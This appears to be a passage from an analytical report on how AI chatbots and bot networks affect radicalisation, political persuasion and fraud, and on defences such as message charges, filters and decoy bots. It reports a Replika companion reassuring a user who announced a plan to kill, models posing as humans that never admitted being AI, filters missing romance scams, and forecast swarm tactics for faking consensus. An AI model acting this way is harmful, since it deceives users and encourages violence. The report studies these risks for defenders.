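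Chen, Nyhan and colleagues also counted "rabbit holes", cases where someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme kind of channel and didn't already subscribe to a channel of that kind. This happened to 3% of participants, and for 1% the recommendation led to an extremist channel. About 85% of views of extremist channels came from people who already subscribed to at least one.

These results are good evidence that people seek out extremist videos, but they don't rule out persuasion. The resentful participants may have got that way by watching similar videos before 2018, and the recording began after YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019. The conclusions about heavy viewers also rest on only about seven people (0.6% of 1,181). If the same 1% of 200 million users followed a recommendation to an extremist channel, that would be 2 million people, although most would presumably watch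 a video and leave.

### Asking convicted extremists

Another approach is to ask what part the internet played in radicalising people who have committed terrorist offences. The 2022 review describes interviews with dozens of jailed offenders, most of whom thought the media had little effect on their own beliefs but strongly influenced other people's. Psychologists call this the third-person effect, and it is also common among people who have never broken the law. Researchers who conducted other interviews with European offenders concluded that propaganda built from mainstream news reports of attacks on Muslims or other groups had played a key role. Offenders may not know what changed their minds, and may have reasons to blame someone else.

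Records of internet use don't depend on people's memories, but they are hard to interpret without a comparison group. Europol notes that many terrorist incidents left a digital footprint, but nearly everything young people do leaves one. Of the people arrested for terrorism offences in the EU in 2025, 130 were 18 or younger. If 95% of them had discussed politics on social media, an investigator would still need to know what share of other teenagers had done the same.

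### Chatbots and extremist beliefs

Official evidence on chatbots is still limited. Europol reports that in 2025 terrorists and violent extremists used them to boost recruitment, spread propaganda and do preliminary research for attacks, but does not say how many people they recruited. Much of the AI-generated propaganda was hateful but legal, partly because most AI tools block illegal content.

The experiments closest to this question concern conspiracy theories, which often feature in extremist propaganda. Hopkins and colleagues' chatbot weakened belief in election fraud most among the firmest believers, which is evidence that argument can reach committed believers. But Costello and colleagues' chatbots could also strengthen conspiracy beliefs in people who were unsure.

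Neither experiment shows how many people a chatbot could make violent. Many people believe that an election was stolen, and most of them never hurt anyone. The participants had also agreed to talk. Outside an experiment, someone who wants to hear that a conspiracy is real will choose a chatbot that agrees with them, while few believers will seek out one that argues against them. A propagandist may therefore find an audience more easily than an equally persuasive debunker.

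### The Windsor Castle case

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, told a police officer in the private grounds of Windsor Castle that he was there to kill the Queen. He was wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow. He had spent much of that month talking to Sarai, an AI companion he had created on the Replika app. Singleton, Gerken and McMahon (2023) reported for the BBC that he and the chatbot exchanged more than 5,000 messages, over 200 a day.

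The judge's sentencing remarks, Hilliard (2023), in *R v Chail*, give the order of events.

| 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early in the year | Chail forms a plan to kill the Queen, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre |
| February to April | He applies to the armed forces and the Ministry of Defence Police, partly to get close to the royal family |
| 9 November | He buys the crossbow |
| 2 December | He joins Replika |
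| 5 December | He tells Sarai that he is an assassin |
| 11 December | Sarai replies that his purpose is to live |
| 22 December | He asks whether he could act earlier than planned, and Sarai reassures him |
| 24 December | He writes that he will die the next day; Sarai replies that it won't let that happen, but agrees that they will be united in death |
| 25 December | He surrenders at the castle |

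The chatbot can't have given Chail the idea, because he had the plan months before he joined Replika and had already bought the weapon. Hilliard concluded that Chail became psychotic in September at the earliest and by Christmas believed he was communicating with an angel through the app. But Chail had planned the killing before he became psychotic, and Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody, to begin in hospital.

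It is harder to say whether the chatbot made Chail more likely to go through with it. A psychiatrist who treated him thought that a lonely, depressed and suicidal man would have been particularly vulnerable to its encouragement. The prosecution's psychiatrist, who disagreed that Chail was psychotic, also thought that its supportive replies might have reinforced his intentions. But Chail told the police that he gave up because he remembered the chatbot telling him that his purpose was to live, and the judge accepted this, so the chatbot may also have helped stop him.

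Nobody can know what Chail would have done without Replika. He might have lost his nerve in mid-December, or he might have fired. The case shows that a companion app could respond with affection and reassurance when a user stated a plan to kill. It doesn't show what a chatbot designed to recruit could do, because Replika's makers weren't trying to persuade Chail of anything. We also can't learn from it how often such conversations end in violence, since people who confide a violent fantasy to a chatbot but don't act on it don't appear in court.

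### Effects too rare for an experiment to find

Even if almost nobody can be talked into violence, a bot that reaches enough people could do great harm. Suppose a bot talks to 100 million people and persuades 1 in a million of them to attack someone. That makes 100 attackers, more than three times the number of people EU police arrested for committing terrorist attacks in 2025.

No experiment could detect this effect. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 political experiments had 76,977 participants in total. If researchers could ethically expose that many people to such a bot, they would have only a 7% chance of seeing at least one attacker. If they saw none, they could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 1 in 26,000, which would allow for up to about 3,900 attackers among 100 million people. They would need 3 million participants to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

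Some people would turn violent even without the bot. If that happened to 1 in a million and the bot doubled the rate, researchers would need about 23 million people in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

Measuring beliefs instead of violence doesn't solve the problem. The average effect in the four propaganda experiments was 0.08 standard deviations. If it moved everyone equally along a bell curve, the number of people beyond a point that only 1 in 100,000 had previously passed would rise by 43%. Across the plausible range of that estimate, the result could be anything from a 13% fall to a 130% rise. Real effects probably vary from person to person, so the uncertainty is greater still.

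National crime figures are more useful for setting an upper limit. If 100 million Europeans used chatbots in 2025, those chatbots can't have turned as many as 1 in a million of them into attackers within the year, because that would be 100 attackers and there were only 45 attacks, down from 58 in 2024. The figures can't rule out a smaller effect, since ten extra attackers in a year could easily pass for an ordinary fluctuation. They also don't show that future chatbots will be harmless, particularly any built for recruitment.

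### Searching for a few attackers among millions

The same low base rate makes future attackers very hard to identify. Suppose an agency screens 100 million people, of whom 1 in 100,000 would commit an attack, a far higher rate than the European arrest figures suggest. Suppose also that its test is far more accurate than any real test of this kind, with 99% *sensitivity* (it flags 99% of future attackers) and 99% *specificity* (it clears 99% of everyone else).

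| | Future attackers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 1,000 | 99,999,000 |
| Flagged | 990 | 999,990 |
| Cleared | 10 | 98,999,010 |

The test flags about a million people, of whom roughly 1 in 1,000 is a future attacker. If investigators spent ten hours on each person, they would need 10 million hours, or a year's work for more than 5,000 staff. They would also put about a million innocent people under suspicion. Wolfowicz and colleagues note that stigmatising whole communities in this way can increase the risk of radicalisation.

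A second test with the same accuracy would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first test's. It would leave 980 future attackers and about 10,000 other people flagged, so 1 in 11 of those flagged would be a real threat. But two tests based on what people read online will tend to make the same mistakes, and both would probably wrongly flag someone who researches extremism for a living.

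Police already rely on a different first filter, reports from people who are worried about someone. A friend or parent can notice a change in behaviour that a general screen would miss. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Latest terrorism-related arrest data released* says that the British public made 25,000 reports in 2025. That is about 100 for every terrorism-related arrest in Great Britain, excluding the Palestine Action cases, although the periods differ slightly and many arrests don't begin with a report.

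### How recruitment differs from fraud

A recruiter with the screening test would get the same list, with 1 potential attacker for every 1,000 harmless people. Fraudsters can use such a list when conversations are cheap. At 20 cents per conversation, a bot could talk to all million people for $200,000, or about $200 for each potential attacker. An extremist group that needs only a few recruits can stop long before the end of the list.

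But recruits don't pay, so a recruiter needs money from elsewhere, while a fraudster can use one victim's money to find the next. The recruiter may also spend that money on a volunteer who backs out. Approaching the wrong person is much riskier for the recruiter too, because that person may call the police or already work for them, whereas someone who sees through a fake investment usually just stops replying.

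The risk of arrest can matter far more to a recruiter than the cost of talking. If 1 approach in 1,000 leads to arrest, and the recruiter would pay $100,000 to avoid it, each approach carries an expected cost of $100 on top of the conversation. Cutting the price of a conversation by 99%, from $20 to 20 cents, then lowers the total by only about a sixth, from $120 to about $100.

The risk of arrest limits how many people a recruiter can approach. If 1 approach in 10,000 produced an attacker and 1 in 1,000 led to the recruiter's arrest, the chance of producing an attacker before being caught would be 1 in 11. Using a bot that was twice as persuasive would raise that to 1 in 6, but using one that was a hundred times faster would not change the odds, because the recruiter would also be caught a hundred times faster.

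Extremists can reduce the danger by letting people come to them. Europol describes how some users who show interest in borderline material on large platforms then move to private networks that share openly terrorist content. Scam compounds similarly sort strangers by their replies. Of the 347 people EU police arrested for jihadist offences in 2025, 91 were suspected propagandists and only five were suspected recruiters. Public propaganda is easier for police to find than private recruitment, so the real difference may be smaller. But most attacks and plots involved people acting alone or in small groups that had formed on their own initiative.

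A bot could also reduce the recruiter's risk of arrest. An operator in a country that won't arrest them may lose only an account when someone reports the conversation. Cheap bot conversations would then help a recruiter almost as much as they help a fraudster. The recruit would still have to prepare an attack where the police can see it. In September 2025, two young men in Belgium who were trying to make explosives came to the authorities' attention because they had searched online for instructions.

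## Judging how far political bots reach

A political bot can't change votes unless people read its posts. News reports about bot networks usually give the number of accounts or posts because they are easy to count. To judge the danger, an assessor needs to know how many of the posts appeared on real people's screens, who those people were, and whether they thought or voted differently afterwards. One of the most thorough attempts to measure these things concerns a campaign that predates ChatGPT.

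### Russia's Twitter campaign in 2016

Before the 2016 American election, the Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as ordinary Americans. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) linked surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts in their feeds. They estimated that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one Russian post in the eight months before the vote.

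Most of those people saw very few of the Russian posts. The most exposed 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures, and the most exposed 10% accounted for 98%. The feeds in the study contained roughly 680,000 Russian posts. That is more than 31,000 for each of the 15 or so most exposed people, but about ten for each person in the least exposed 90%. These figures overstate what people read, because they include posts people never scrolled down to.

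In the last month of the election campaign, the average feed contained four Russian posts a day, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media. People who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents. The Russian campaign favoured Donald Trump, so it mostly reached people already likely to vote for him.

Eady and colleagues surveyed the same people in April and just before the election. They found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's views on eight issues, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or how they voted. The best estimate was that exposure lowered Trump's vote among these users by 0.18 percentage points, with a plausible range from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78.

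That range applies only to Twitter users, who were about 21% of American adults. If 0.78% of them, the top of the range, had switched from Hillary Clinton to Trump, the gap between the candidates would have moved by about 0.33 points among all adults, less than half of Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin. This calculation counts each switch twice because it takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other.

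The study was observational, and its evidence on heavy exposure comes from a small group of mostly committed Republicans, so it can't show how thousands of Russian posts would have affected undecided voters. It also leaves out other platforms, hacked documents, and any loss of trust in elections caused by the news that Russia had interfered.

The top 1% of the Russian accounts produced 89% of the exposures, and by election day at least three-quarters of exposures came from ordinary users' retweets. If the operators had doubled the number of accounts in the other 99%, and the new accounts had produced as few exposures as the old ones, total exposure would have risen by only 11%. AI would therefore have helped the operators much more by creating more accounts like the top 1% than by creating more like the rest.

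### What AI-run networks have achieved

An early AI bot network had a very small audience. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) identified 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write posts. They named the network fox8 after one of the websites it promoted. They found it by searching for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT used when refusing requests and some bots had posted by mistake.

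The fox8 accounts had 74 followers each on average, and about 14 of those were other fox8 accounts. That leaves around 60 outside followers per account, or at most 69,000 people in total, and fewer if some followers were fake or followed more than one bot. The bots could also reach strangers by replying to them, so their full reach could be higher.

The network mainly promoted cryptocurrency, and such promotions can be profitable even with a small audience. If 1 in 10,000 of those 69,000 people lost $5,000 each, the operator would take about $35,000 from seven victims. A political campaign with the same success rate would gain about seven votes.

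Searching for posts in which bots accidentally reveal themselves finds careless operators but can miss better-run networks, which may have had larger audiences. Yang and Menczer also found that software designed to recognise AI-written text couldn't reliably tell these bots from people.

In July 2024 the US Justice Department said it had disrupted 968 accounts in a Russian network that used AI. If each account had as many outside followers as a fox8 bot, together they could have directly reached at most about 58,000 people. One account with a million followers could reach 17 times as many.

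AI companies' reports on the campaigns they have shut down show a similar pattern. They often use the six-level Breakout Scale, which rates how far a campaign has spread beyond its own accounts. According to The Decoder, none of the campaigns in OpenAI's first such report, in 2024, rose above the second level. Some had replied to their own posts to look popular, so an assessor should subtract a campaign's own likes and replies before judging its reach.

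Operators did little better in 2026. OpenAI rated a China-linked campaign, Tech and Tariffs, at the lowest level because it was active on one platform and showed no sign of spreading. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes how Chinese operators tried to exploit local worries about American data centres. That campaign also showed no meaningful spread beyond its own activity.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes AI-written posts from a single batch, some of which got tens of thousands of views while others got almost none. OpenAI thought the difference came mainly from the popularity of the accounts that posted them, not the use of AI. In a separate scam, targeted advertisements seem to have brought in much of the audience. Both cases suggest that an operator needs a way to reach people before better writing makes much difference.

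These reports cover only campaigns that the companies caught, and a company can't see what people do with open models on their own computers. The companies also have an interest in showing that they acted before a campaign did much harm. A low Breakout rating shows that a campaign didn't spread, but not whether it persuaded the few people it reached.

### Why some researchers expect swarms to do better

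Schroeder and colleagues accept that the 2016 campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. But they argue that people had to run it, which limited how fast it could work, how much it could post and how often it could try something new. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI agents that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to responses as they arrive, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

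A swarm of bots could start by mapping who talks to whom on a social network and finding communities that might be receptive. Its personas would join, adopt the local slang and concerns, and stay for months. Once accepted, they could all start promoting the same view. People often judge an opinion partly by how many of their peers seem to hold it, so members might change their minds without hearing a good argument.

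Bots could create a false majority most easily in small communities. If 30 residents were discussing a planning dispute in a town's online group, 40 convincing fake residents would form a majority. Forty accounts would be too few to notice in a national debate. But residents of a small town may know one another, so the bots would need more skill to pass as locals.

Swarms could also exploit recommendation algorithms, which tend to show a post to more people if it quickly gets likes and replies. Bots can supply that early activity, and older networks already do. A pair of fox8 accounts was about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as a pair from a comparison group whose accounts had posted the same telltale phrase. These replies evidently hadn't earned the fox8 accounts many followers. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to supply early activity less conspicuously, because their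 members could write different things at different times.

They also expect swarms to improve by trial and error, perhaps running thousands of experiments an hour and spreading whichever messages work best. This would require a large audience. Suppose 1% of readers respond to one message and 1.2% to another. An operator would have to show each message to about 43,000 people to have a good chance of telling which was better, so a single test would need more people than could have followed fox8. A thousand such tests an hour would take 86 million views an hour. If one message worked twice as well as the other, about 2,300 views of each would be enough, but a thousand tests would still need 4.6 million views. Trial and error therefore helps an operator who already has an audience much more than one who is trying to find one.

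Some of what Schroeder and colleagues describe has already happened. They point to Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network that has copied the same articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI models will absorb them in training. Candid.Technology describes a commercial service Anthropic uncovered that ran fake political personas for at least four campaigns and kept records of each persona's character and past interactions. MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026) reports that Chinese operators used thousands of fake accounts to file complaints against dissidents' accounts.

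| Tactic | Evidence so far | What it mostly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bots that repost and reply to one another | Observed | Numbers |
| Mass complaints against critics' accounts | Observed | Numbers |
| Flooding the web with articles for AI models to learn from | Attempts observed, effect uncertain | Numbers |
| Fake personas with consistent histories | Observed | Some skill |
| Thousands of AI personas harassing one person | Forecast | Numbers and coordination |
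| AI personas that win a community's trust over months | Forecast | Skill |
| A false consensus across many communities | Forecast | Numbers, skill and coordination |
| Constant automated experiments | Forecast | Coordination and a large audience |

The tactics that operators already use mostly require large numbers of bots, while the predicted harms that most worry Schroeder and colleagues would also require skill or coordination. They call these routes to harm conditional because much depends on how platforms are designed and what they reward. They also expect some trends to reduce the harm, such as people moving to smaller groups or relying more on trusted news outlets.

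### Why sceptics expect little change

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. False stories were already cheap to write and free to read before chatbots, and most of them went unnoticed. The people who read a lot of them tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions. They look for such stories and can already find more than they have time to read. The paper also cites as evidence that conspiracy theories are easy to find online everywhere but more popular in more corrupt countries.

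Attention is also limited. Someone who spends half an hour a day reading about politics won't spend five hours just because there are ten times as many articles. To be read, a new false story has to replace news, entertainment or another false story.

Better writing wouldn't help much if few people saw it. Simon, Altay and Mercier cite an estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable content before the balance tipped towards misinformation, because people see so much more reliable content. Getting a tailored message to its reader also still takes resources.

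Distrust also limits bots' reach. An unknown account lacks the reputation of a well-known newspaper or broadcaster, which has spent years building an audience and has rivals eager to expose its mistakes. Most people have some practice at ignoring strangers who want to argue, and they can block them, restrict replies to people they know, or move to groups where members recognise one another. If bots became a serious nuisance, platforms could demand payment or proof of identity. An operator who used bots to befriend people would also risk a backlash, since someone who discovered that a friend of a year was a bot meant to persuade them would probably resent whoever paid for it.

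Political opinions are particularly hard to change. Most people have held their party loyalties for years, and someone who changes their mind after one conversation will hear the opposite view many times before the election. A bot has a better chance of persuading someone to buy an obscure cryptocurrency, which they may have no opinion about.

Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that the most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. A message that persuades 1 in 1,000 readers and reaches 10 million people changes 10,000 minds, while one that is five times as persuasive but reaches 100,000 people changes 500.

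Some sceptics still think AI can do harm. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect that changing public opinion durably on a large scale will remain difficult. They think AI will matter more by helping groups with few resources produce content and monitor people, and by letting governments that control AI development build their preferred version of events into the models. A government that runs the main television channels already has the audience that an anonymous bot would struggle to reach.

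### How the two sides answer each other

People's limited attention is a strong reason to doubt that more posts will persuade more people, but some tactics don't need a large audience. A flood of false complaints works if a platform's moderators or software act on it. Articles written for AI models to learn from need no human readers at first, although the copied websites show only that someone is trying this, not that the claims have affected the models' output. Harassment only has to reach its target. If a journalist stopped reporting after receiving 5,000 abusive messages, the campaign would have succeeded even if nobody else had read them.

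Sceptics can reply that these are mostly ways of silencing people or corrupting sources, so they don't show that bots can persuade the public. They are still political harms, and an assessor who measured only changes in opinion would miss them.

The two sides also draw different lessons from the hit accounts in the Russian campaign. If success were mostly luck, cheap AI would be very useful, because an operator with ten times as many accounts could expect about ten times as many hits, at least until the accounts began competing for the same readers. Extra accounts would add little if success depended on something scarce, such as an existing reputation or a celebrity's endorsement. OpenAI's finding that popular accounts got the views fits the second explanation better, but it doesn't show how those accounts became popular.

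The argument about trust has weakened since 2023, when Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the possibility of bots that form relationships with people as "entirely speculative". Anthropic has since documented such bots on the dating apps described earlier. But the apps' users had joined to meet someone, and the operator wanted their money, so these cases don't show that such bots could change how people vote.

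Operators can also invent a source that looks trustworthy. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an "expert community" based in Israel. People may trust an institute with a respectable name more than a thousand anonymous accounts, but the institute still has to reach them.

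Recognising a bot may protect people less than the sceptics hope. When Chen and colleagues had a chatbot argue about immigration, it was just as persuasive when it said it was an AI as when it claimed to be human. Recognising a bot could still discourage people from starting a conversation, but the experiment couldn't measure that because it recruited people to talk to the chatbot.

Schroeder and colleagues doubt that platforms will do enough about bots unless someone makes them. Fake accounts increase the activity figures that attract advertisers, and users can't easily leave for a cleaner site if they can't tell which accounts are fake. But a platform would lose its audience if bots made it unusable. Schroeder and colleagues therefore expect platforms to keep bots at a tolerable level without eliminating them.

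Both sides worry about lost trust. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may be glad to be caught, because people who hear that bots are everywhere may stop believing anything they read. Simon, Altay and Mercier warn that exaggerated fears of AI could make people distrust accurate news. An agency that announces that it has found a bot network could limit this damage by saying how few people saw it.

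Much of the sceptics' evidence comes from rich democracies with strong news media, as Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge. In a country where the press is weak and most people get their news from messaging groups, bots might meet less competition.

### What a persuaded voter costs

The earlier estimate by Chen and colleagues, that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter and conventional advertising $100, is useful here because it includes the cost of finding an audience. For the chatbot, the calculation is:

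> cost per persuaded voter = cost of getting and holding one conversation ÷ share of conversations that persuade

They assumed that 5% of conversations persuade someone, and tried three ways of finding people to talk to.

| How people were recruited | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same platforms, with a $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 |
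| Paid survey website | $2.39 | $48 |

The two advertising figures count anyone who made at least one statement to the chatbot. In the paid campaign, 102 people did so but only 73 made a second statement. If only those 73 had a real conversation, the cost per persuaded voter rises from $53 to about $73.

The AI accounted for about five cents of the cost of each conversation. A free chatbot would lower the top figure only from $74 to $73, while one twice as persuasive would halve it to $37. Cheaper conversations greatly increased the number of people worth pursuing in Herley's model of fraud, but they make almost no difference here because nearly all the money goes on getting people to talk.

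The chatbot's apparent advantage over advertising depends on how much of the effect measured in a survey would remain in real life. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts to estimate this for video advertisements, and the median answer was 14%. To be cautious, they used the lowest answer, 1%, but they did not reduce the chatbot's effect in this way. The table applies the same range of assumptions to both the chatbot and advertisements, using their price of five cents each time an advertisement is shown.

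| Share of the survey effect that survives | Video advertisement | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,800–$7,400 |
| 14% | $7 | $340–$530 |
| 100% | $1 | $48–$74 |

The published comparison uses the advertisement's figure from the top row and the chatbot's from the bottom row. If advertisements keep 14% of their effect, they are cheaper than the chatbot even if it keeps all of its effect. The chatbot may well keep more of its effect, since people who choose to hold a conversation are paying attention, while people waiting for a video to start may not be. But even if advertisements keep only 1%, the chatbot must keep at least 48% to 74% to be cheaper, depending on how it finds people.

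The term "persuaded voter" also overstates the effect. The 5% is based on how many more people, about a month after the conversation, supported letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. Someone can change their mind about college fees and still vote for the same party.

An operator could avoid paying for advertisements by having bots message strangers. Suppose each message costs one cent, each conversation costs another five cents, and 5% of conversations persuade the person. If 1 person in 100 agrees to talk, each persuaded person costs $21. If 1 in 1,000 agrees, the cost is $201, and at 1 in 10,000 it is about $2,000. The share of people willing to discuss politics with an unknown account can therefore make a campaign cheap or prohibitively expensive, even if the bot's skill stays the same.

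The company behind a popular chatbot doesn't have this problem, because its users start the conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, and that AI companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Over eight weeks, Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot moved opinion on an economic policy by the equivalent of one percentage point. If a chatbot with 100 million users had the same effect on all of them, it would change about a million people's views on the policy, more than 17 times the 57,000 people Chen and colleagues thought they could persuade by advertising to half the adults in America.

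## Choosing defences and checking that they work

A defence can raise the cost of each attempt, waste the attacker's effort on people who will never pay, reduce the gain from each success, or leave fewer people susceptible. In 2012, Herley thought security work had concentrated on making attacks succeed less often and had hardly tried to waste attackers' effort. Most evidence comes from fraud, where banks can count losses. Limits on accounts and bulk messages also hinder political bots and recruiters, but a bank's payment checks can't stop someone from changing their vote.

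### Raising the cost of each contact

Suppose a platform charged senders $1 for every first message to a stranger. The table applies this charge to the weak bot and the skilled team from the first example, which each took $2 million.

| (invented figures) | Weak bot | Skilled team |
|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 10,000,000 | 200 |
| Takings | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Cost of the charge | $10,000,000 | $200 |
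| Left over, before other costs | −$8,000,000 | $1,999,800 |

The charge makes the bot unprofitable, since it would lose money at anything above 20 cents per contact, but hardly affects the team. The bot's operator could respond by buying a list of likely victims. If a tenth of the population contained half of the victims, the bot would contact 1 million people, take $1 million and break even. A charge therefore also encourages mass fraudsters to target their victims.

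Ordinary users would resent paying $1 to write to a stranger. A deposit that senders get back when the recipient replies would cost them less. Someone who wrote to 20 strangers a year and heard from half of them would lose $10, while the bot's operator, who gets one reply per 200 messages, would recover only $50,000 of the $10 million in deposits. Neither the fee nor the deposit would stop the fake delivery fee scam, because the buyer writes first in that scam. To deter it, the platform would have to charge for the advertisement.

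Identity checks and limits on bulk messaging can have a similar effect without a charge. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that scammers often set up profiles with identities that cost $70 to $100. If a platform closes a $70 profile after it has contacted 100 strangers, the identity adds 70 cents to the cost of each contact. If the profile lasts for 10,000 contacts, it adds less than a cent. Identity checks therefore do little against mass fraud unless the platform also closes bad accounts quickly. They also exclude some honest people who lack suitable documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous.

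Fraudsters adapt to such obstacles. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, led to a market in cheap solutions. In the Commonwealth Bank of Australia's *Why human behaviour remains key to scam prevention* (2026), the bank's head of fraud describes scams moving from ordinary text messages to iMessage and RCS, a newer messaging standard. A phone company that saw fewer scam texts might therefore have pushed scams onto other services without reducing the total. A steady or falling price for fake accounts is also a sign that the checks aren't working.

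Raids on scam compounds raise scammers' labour costs. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines, and cite an estimate that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of perpetrators. Raids can also harm trafficked workers if police treat them as criminals, so the researchers recommend giving the workers legal immunity and help to return home. Raids will become less effective if chatbots replace the workers, because chatbots don't need a building full of people that police can find.

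### Safeguards in AI models

A chatbot that always admitted to being an AI would be of little use in a romance scam. Gressel and colleagues instructed three models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7) to pose as a person, then asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times per question. None admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 tests. Companies have since replaced these models, so the result may not apply to current ones.

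The researchers also tested three content filters, which check messages for harmful material. They used 250 artificial conversations of each kind and counted a conversation as flagged if the filter flagged any message in it.

| Conversation | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
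| Romance scam | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The filters flagged some romance scams, but when the researchers read those conversations, they found that only harmless remarks had triggered the flags. OpenAI's filter, for example, had classed a compliment about someone's awkwardness as harassment. Each romance conversation covered seven days of friendly talk from the stage before anyone mentions money, and no single message was suspicious. Google's and OpenAI's filters mainly detect abuse and other harmful speech, so they missed the tax and shopping scams too. Llama Guard caught most of those, probably because they contain threats or odd payment requests.

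Gressel and colleagues therefore propose checking whole conversations for patterns, such as sudden intimacy followed by talk of investments. A dating site would often see too little of the conversation to do this. In August 2026, SC Media's *Talk to the LLM* reported on research by Ariana Mirian of the company BeeSafe AI, who found that about two-thirds of scammers asked to move to another app after about 25 exchanges. Scammers asked for money after about 60 exchanges. Unless the scammer uses an open model, the company that supplies the chatbot can see the messages the chatbot writes for every app, so the company is better placed to spot the pattern.

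Checking whole conversations would also give ordinary users less privacy and cause false alarms. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were a scam, a detector that caught 95% of scams and wrongly flagged 1% of other conversations would flag more than ten innocent conversations for each scam it caught. A platform could use such a flag to show a warning, but not to close accounts automatically.

### Wasting fraudsters' time with decoys

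Herley proposed lowering victim density by adding false targets that look promising but never pay, because in his model the number of victims falls faster than the density. With a gain-to-cost ratio of 20 and the 90% accurate ranking, a tenfold drop in density from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 cuts the share of the population who become victims 45-fold. A tenfold drop from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million cuts it 3,500-fold.

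Decoys would achieve less than these figures suggest. Each figure includes a factor of ten from having fewer viable people, a number that decoys don't change. With decoys, the number of victims would therefore fall about 4.5-fold in the first case and 350-fold in the second. Diluting the population tenfold would also take nine decoys for every real person.

Defenders need far fewer decoys if the decoys look like ideal victims. Suppose a fraudster can't tell decoys from viable targets, nets $2,000 from each success and loses $20 on each decoy. The fraud stops being profitable once there are 100 decoys for every viable target. In a population of 200 million where 1 person in 10,000 is viable, the defender would need 2 million decoys. At 20 cents per conversation, these would cost $400,000, which is 1% of the $40 million the fraudster could otherwise take.

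Real decoy programmes are much smaller. The British phone company O2 launched Daisy, an AI "granny" that answers scam calls, in November 2024. ISPreview's *O2 UK Reveals First Insights from AI Granny* (2025) reported two months later that Daisy had talked to more than 1,000 scammers and wasted hundreds of hours of their time. If that means 500 hours, Daisy took up about as much time as one or two full-time scammers would work in those two months.

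The Commonwealth Bank's decoys do more. According to Reverse Australia's *CBA AI Decoys Log 272,000 Conversations With Scammers*, they had held over 272,000 conversations, and on one afternoon six staff supervised 2,249 at once. If each scammer handled 20 chats at a time, those 2,249 conversations would have occupied about 110 people. The article cites an estimate of 500,000 scammers worldwide.

Decoys can also collect information, particularly the details of mule accounts. In one conversation, a scammer posing as Elon Musk exchanged 258 messages with the bank's decoy over 48 hours, first asking for Bitcoin but eventually giving an Australian account number. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) studied a system that wrote to 2,638 email addresses belonging to known scammers over five months. Just under half replied, and about 32% of those disclosed an account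 or similar details, which is roughly one disclosure for every six addresses. A person checked every message before it was sent, so the system still needed some human work.

Decoys rarely affect ordinary users, but they can waste the time of someone who has really dialled a wrong number. Mirian's system held more than 1,000 scam conversations, which lasted seven or eight days on average. It reviewed each conversation every ten exchanges and ended it if the other person turned out not to be a scammer.

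### Do decoys still work against bots?

When the Commonwealth Bank introduced its decoy bots, it argued that every minute a scammer spends with a bot is a minute they aren't targeting an Australian (CommBank, 2025). That is true of a human scammer, who can handle only a limited number of chats, but a scammer's chatbot can talk to the decoy and the Australian at the same time.

If a wasted conversation costs the fraudster 20 cents instead of $20, making the fraud unprofitable takes 10,000 decoys per viable target. The same population would need 200 million decoys, which would cost the defender $40 million, as much as the fraudster could steal. Wasting fraudsters' time is a cheap defence only while conversation costs them much more than it costs the defender. Mirian found that most scammers were still human in August 2026, so decoys may remain useful for a while.

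Collecting scammers' account details should remain more effective when scams are automated, because a chatbot still has to tell its target where to send the money. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* simulates scammers who must decide whether each person they talk to is a decoy. The scammers have 50 mule accounts and lose each one whose details a decoy obtains.

| Change in the simulation | Decoys that obtain details | Conversations before the accounts run out | Scammer's total earnings |
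|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation costs an eighth as much | 22% → 32% | 758 → 543 | About the same |
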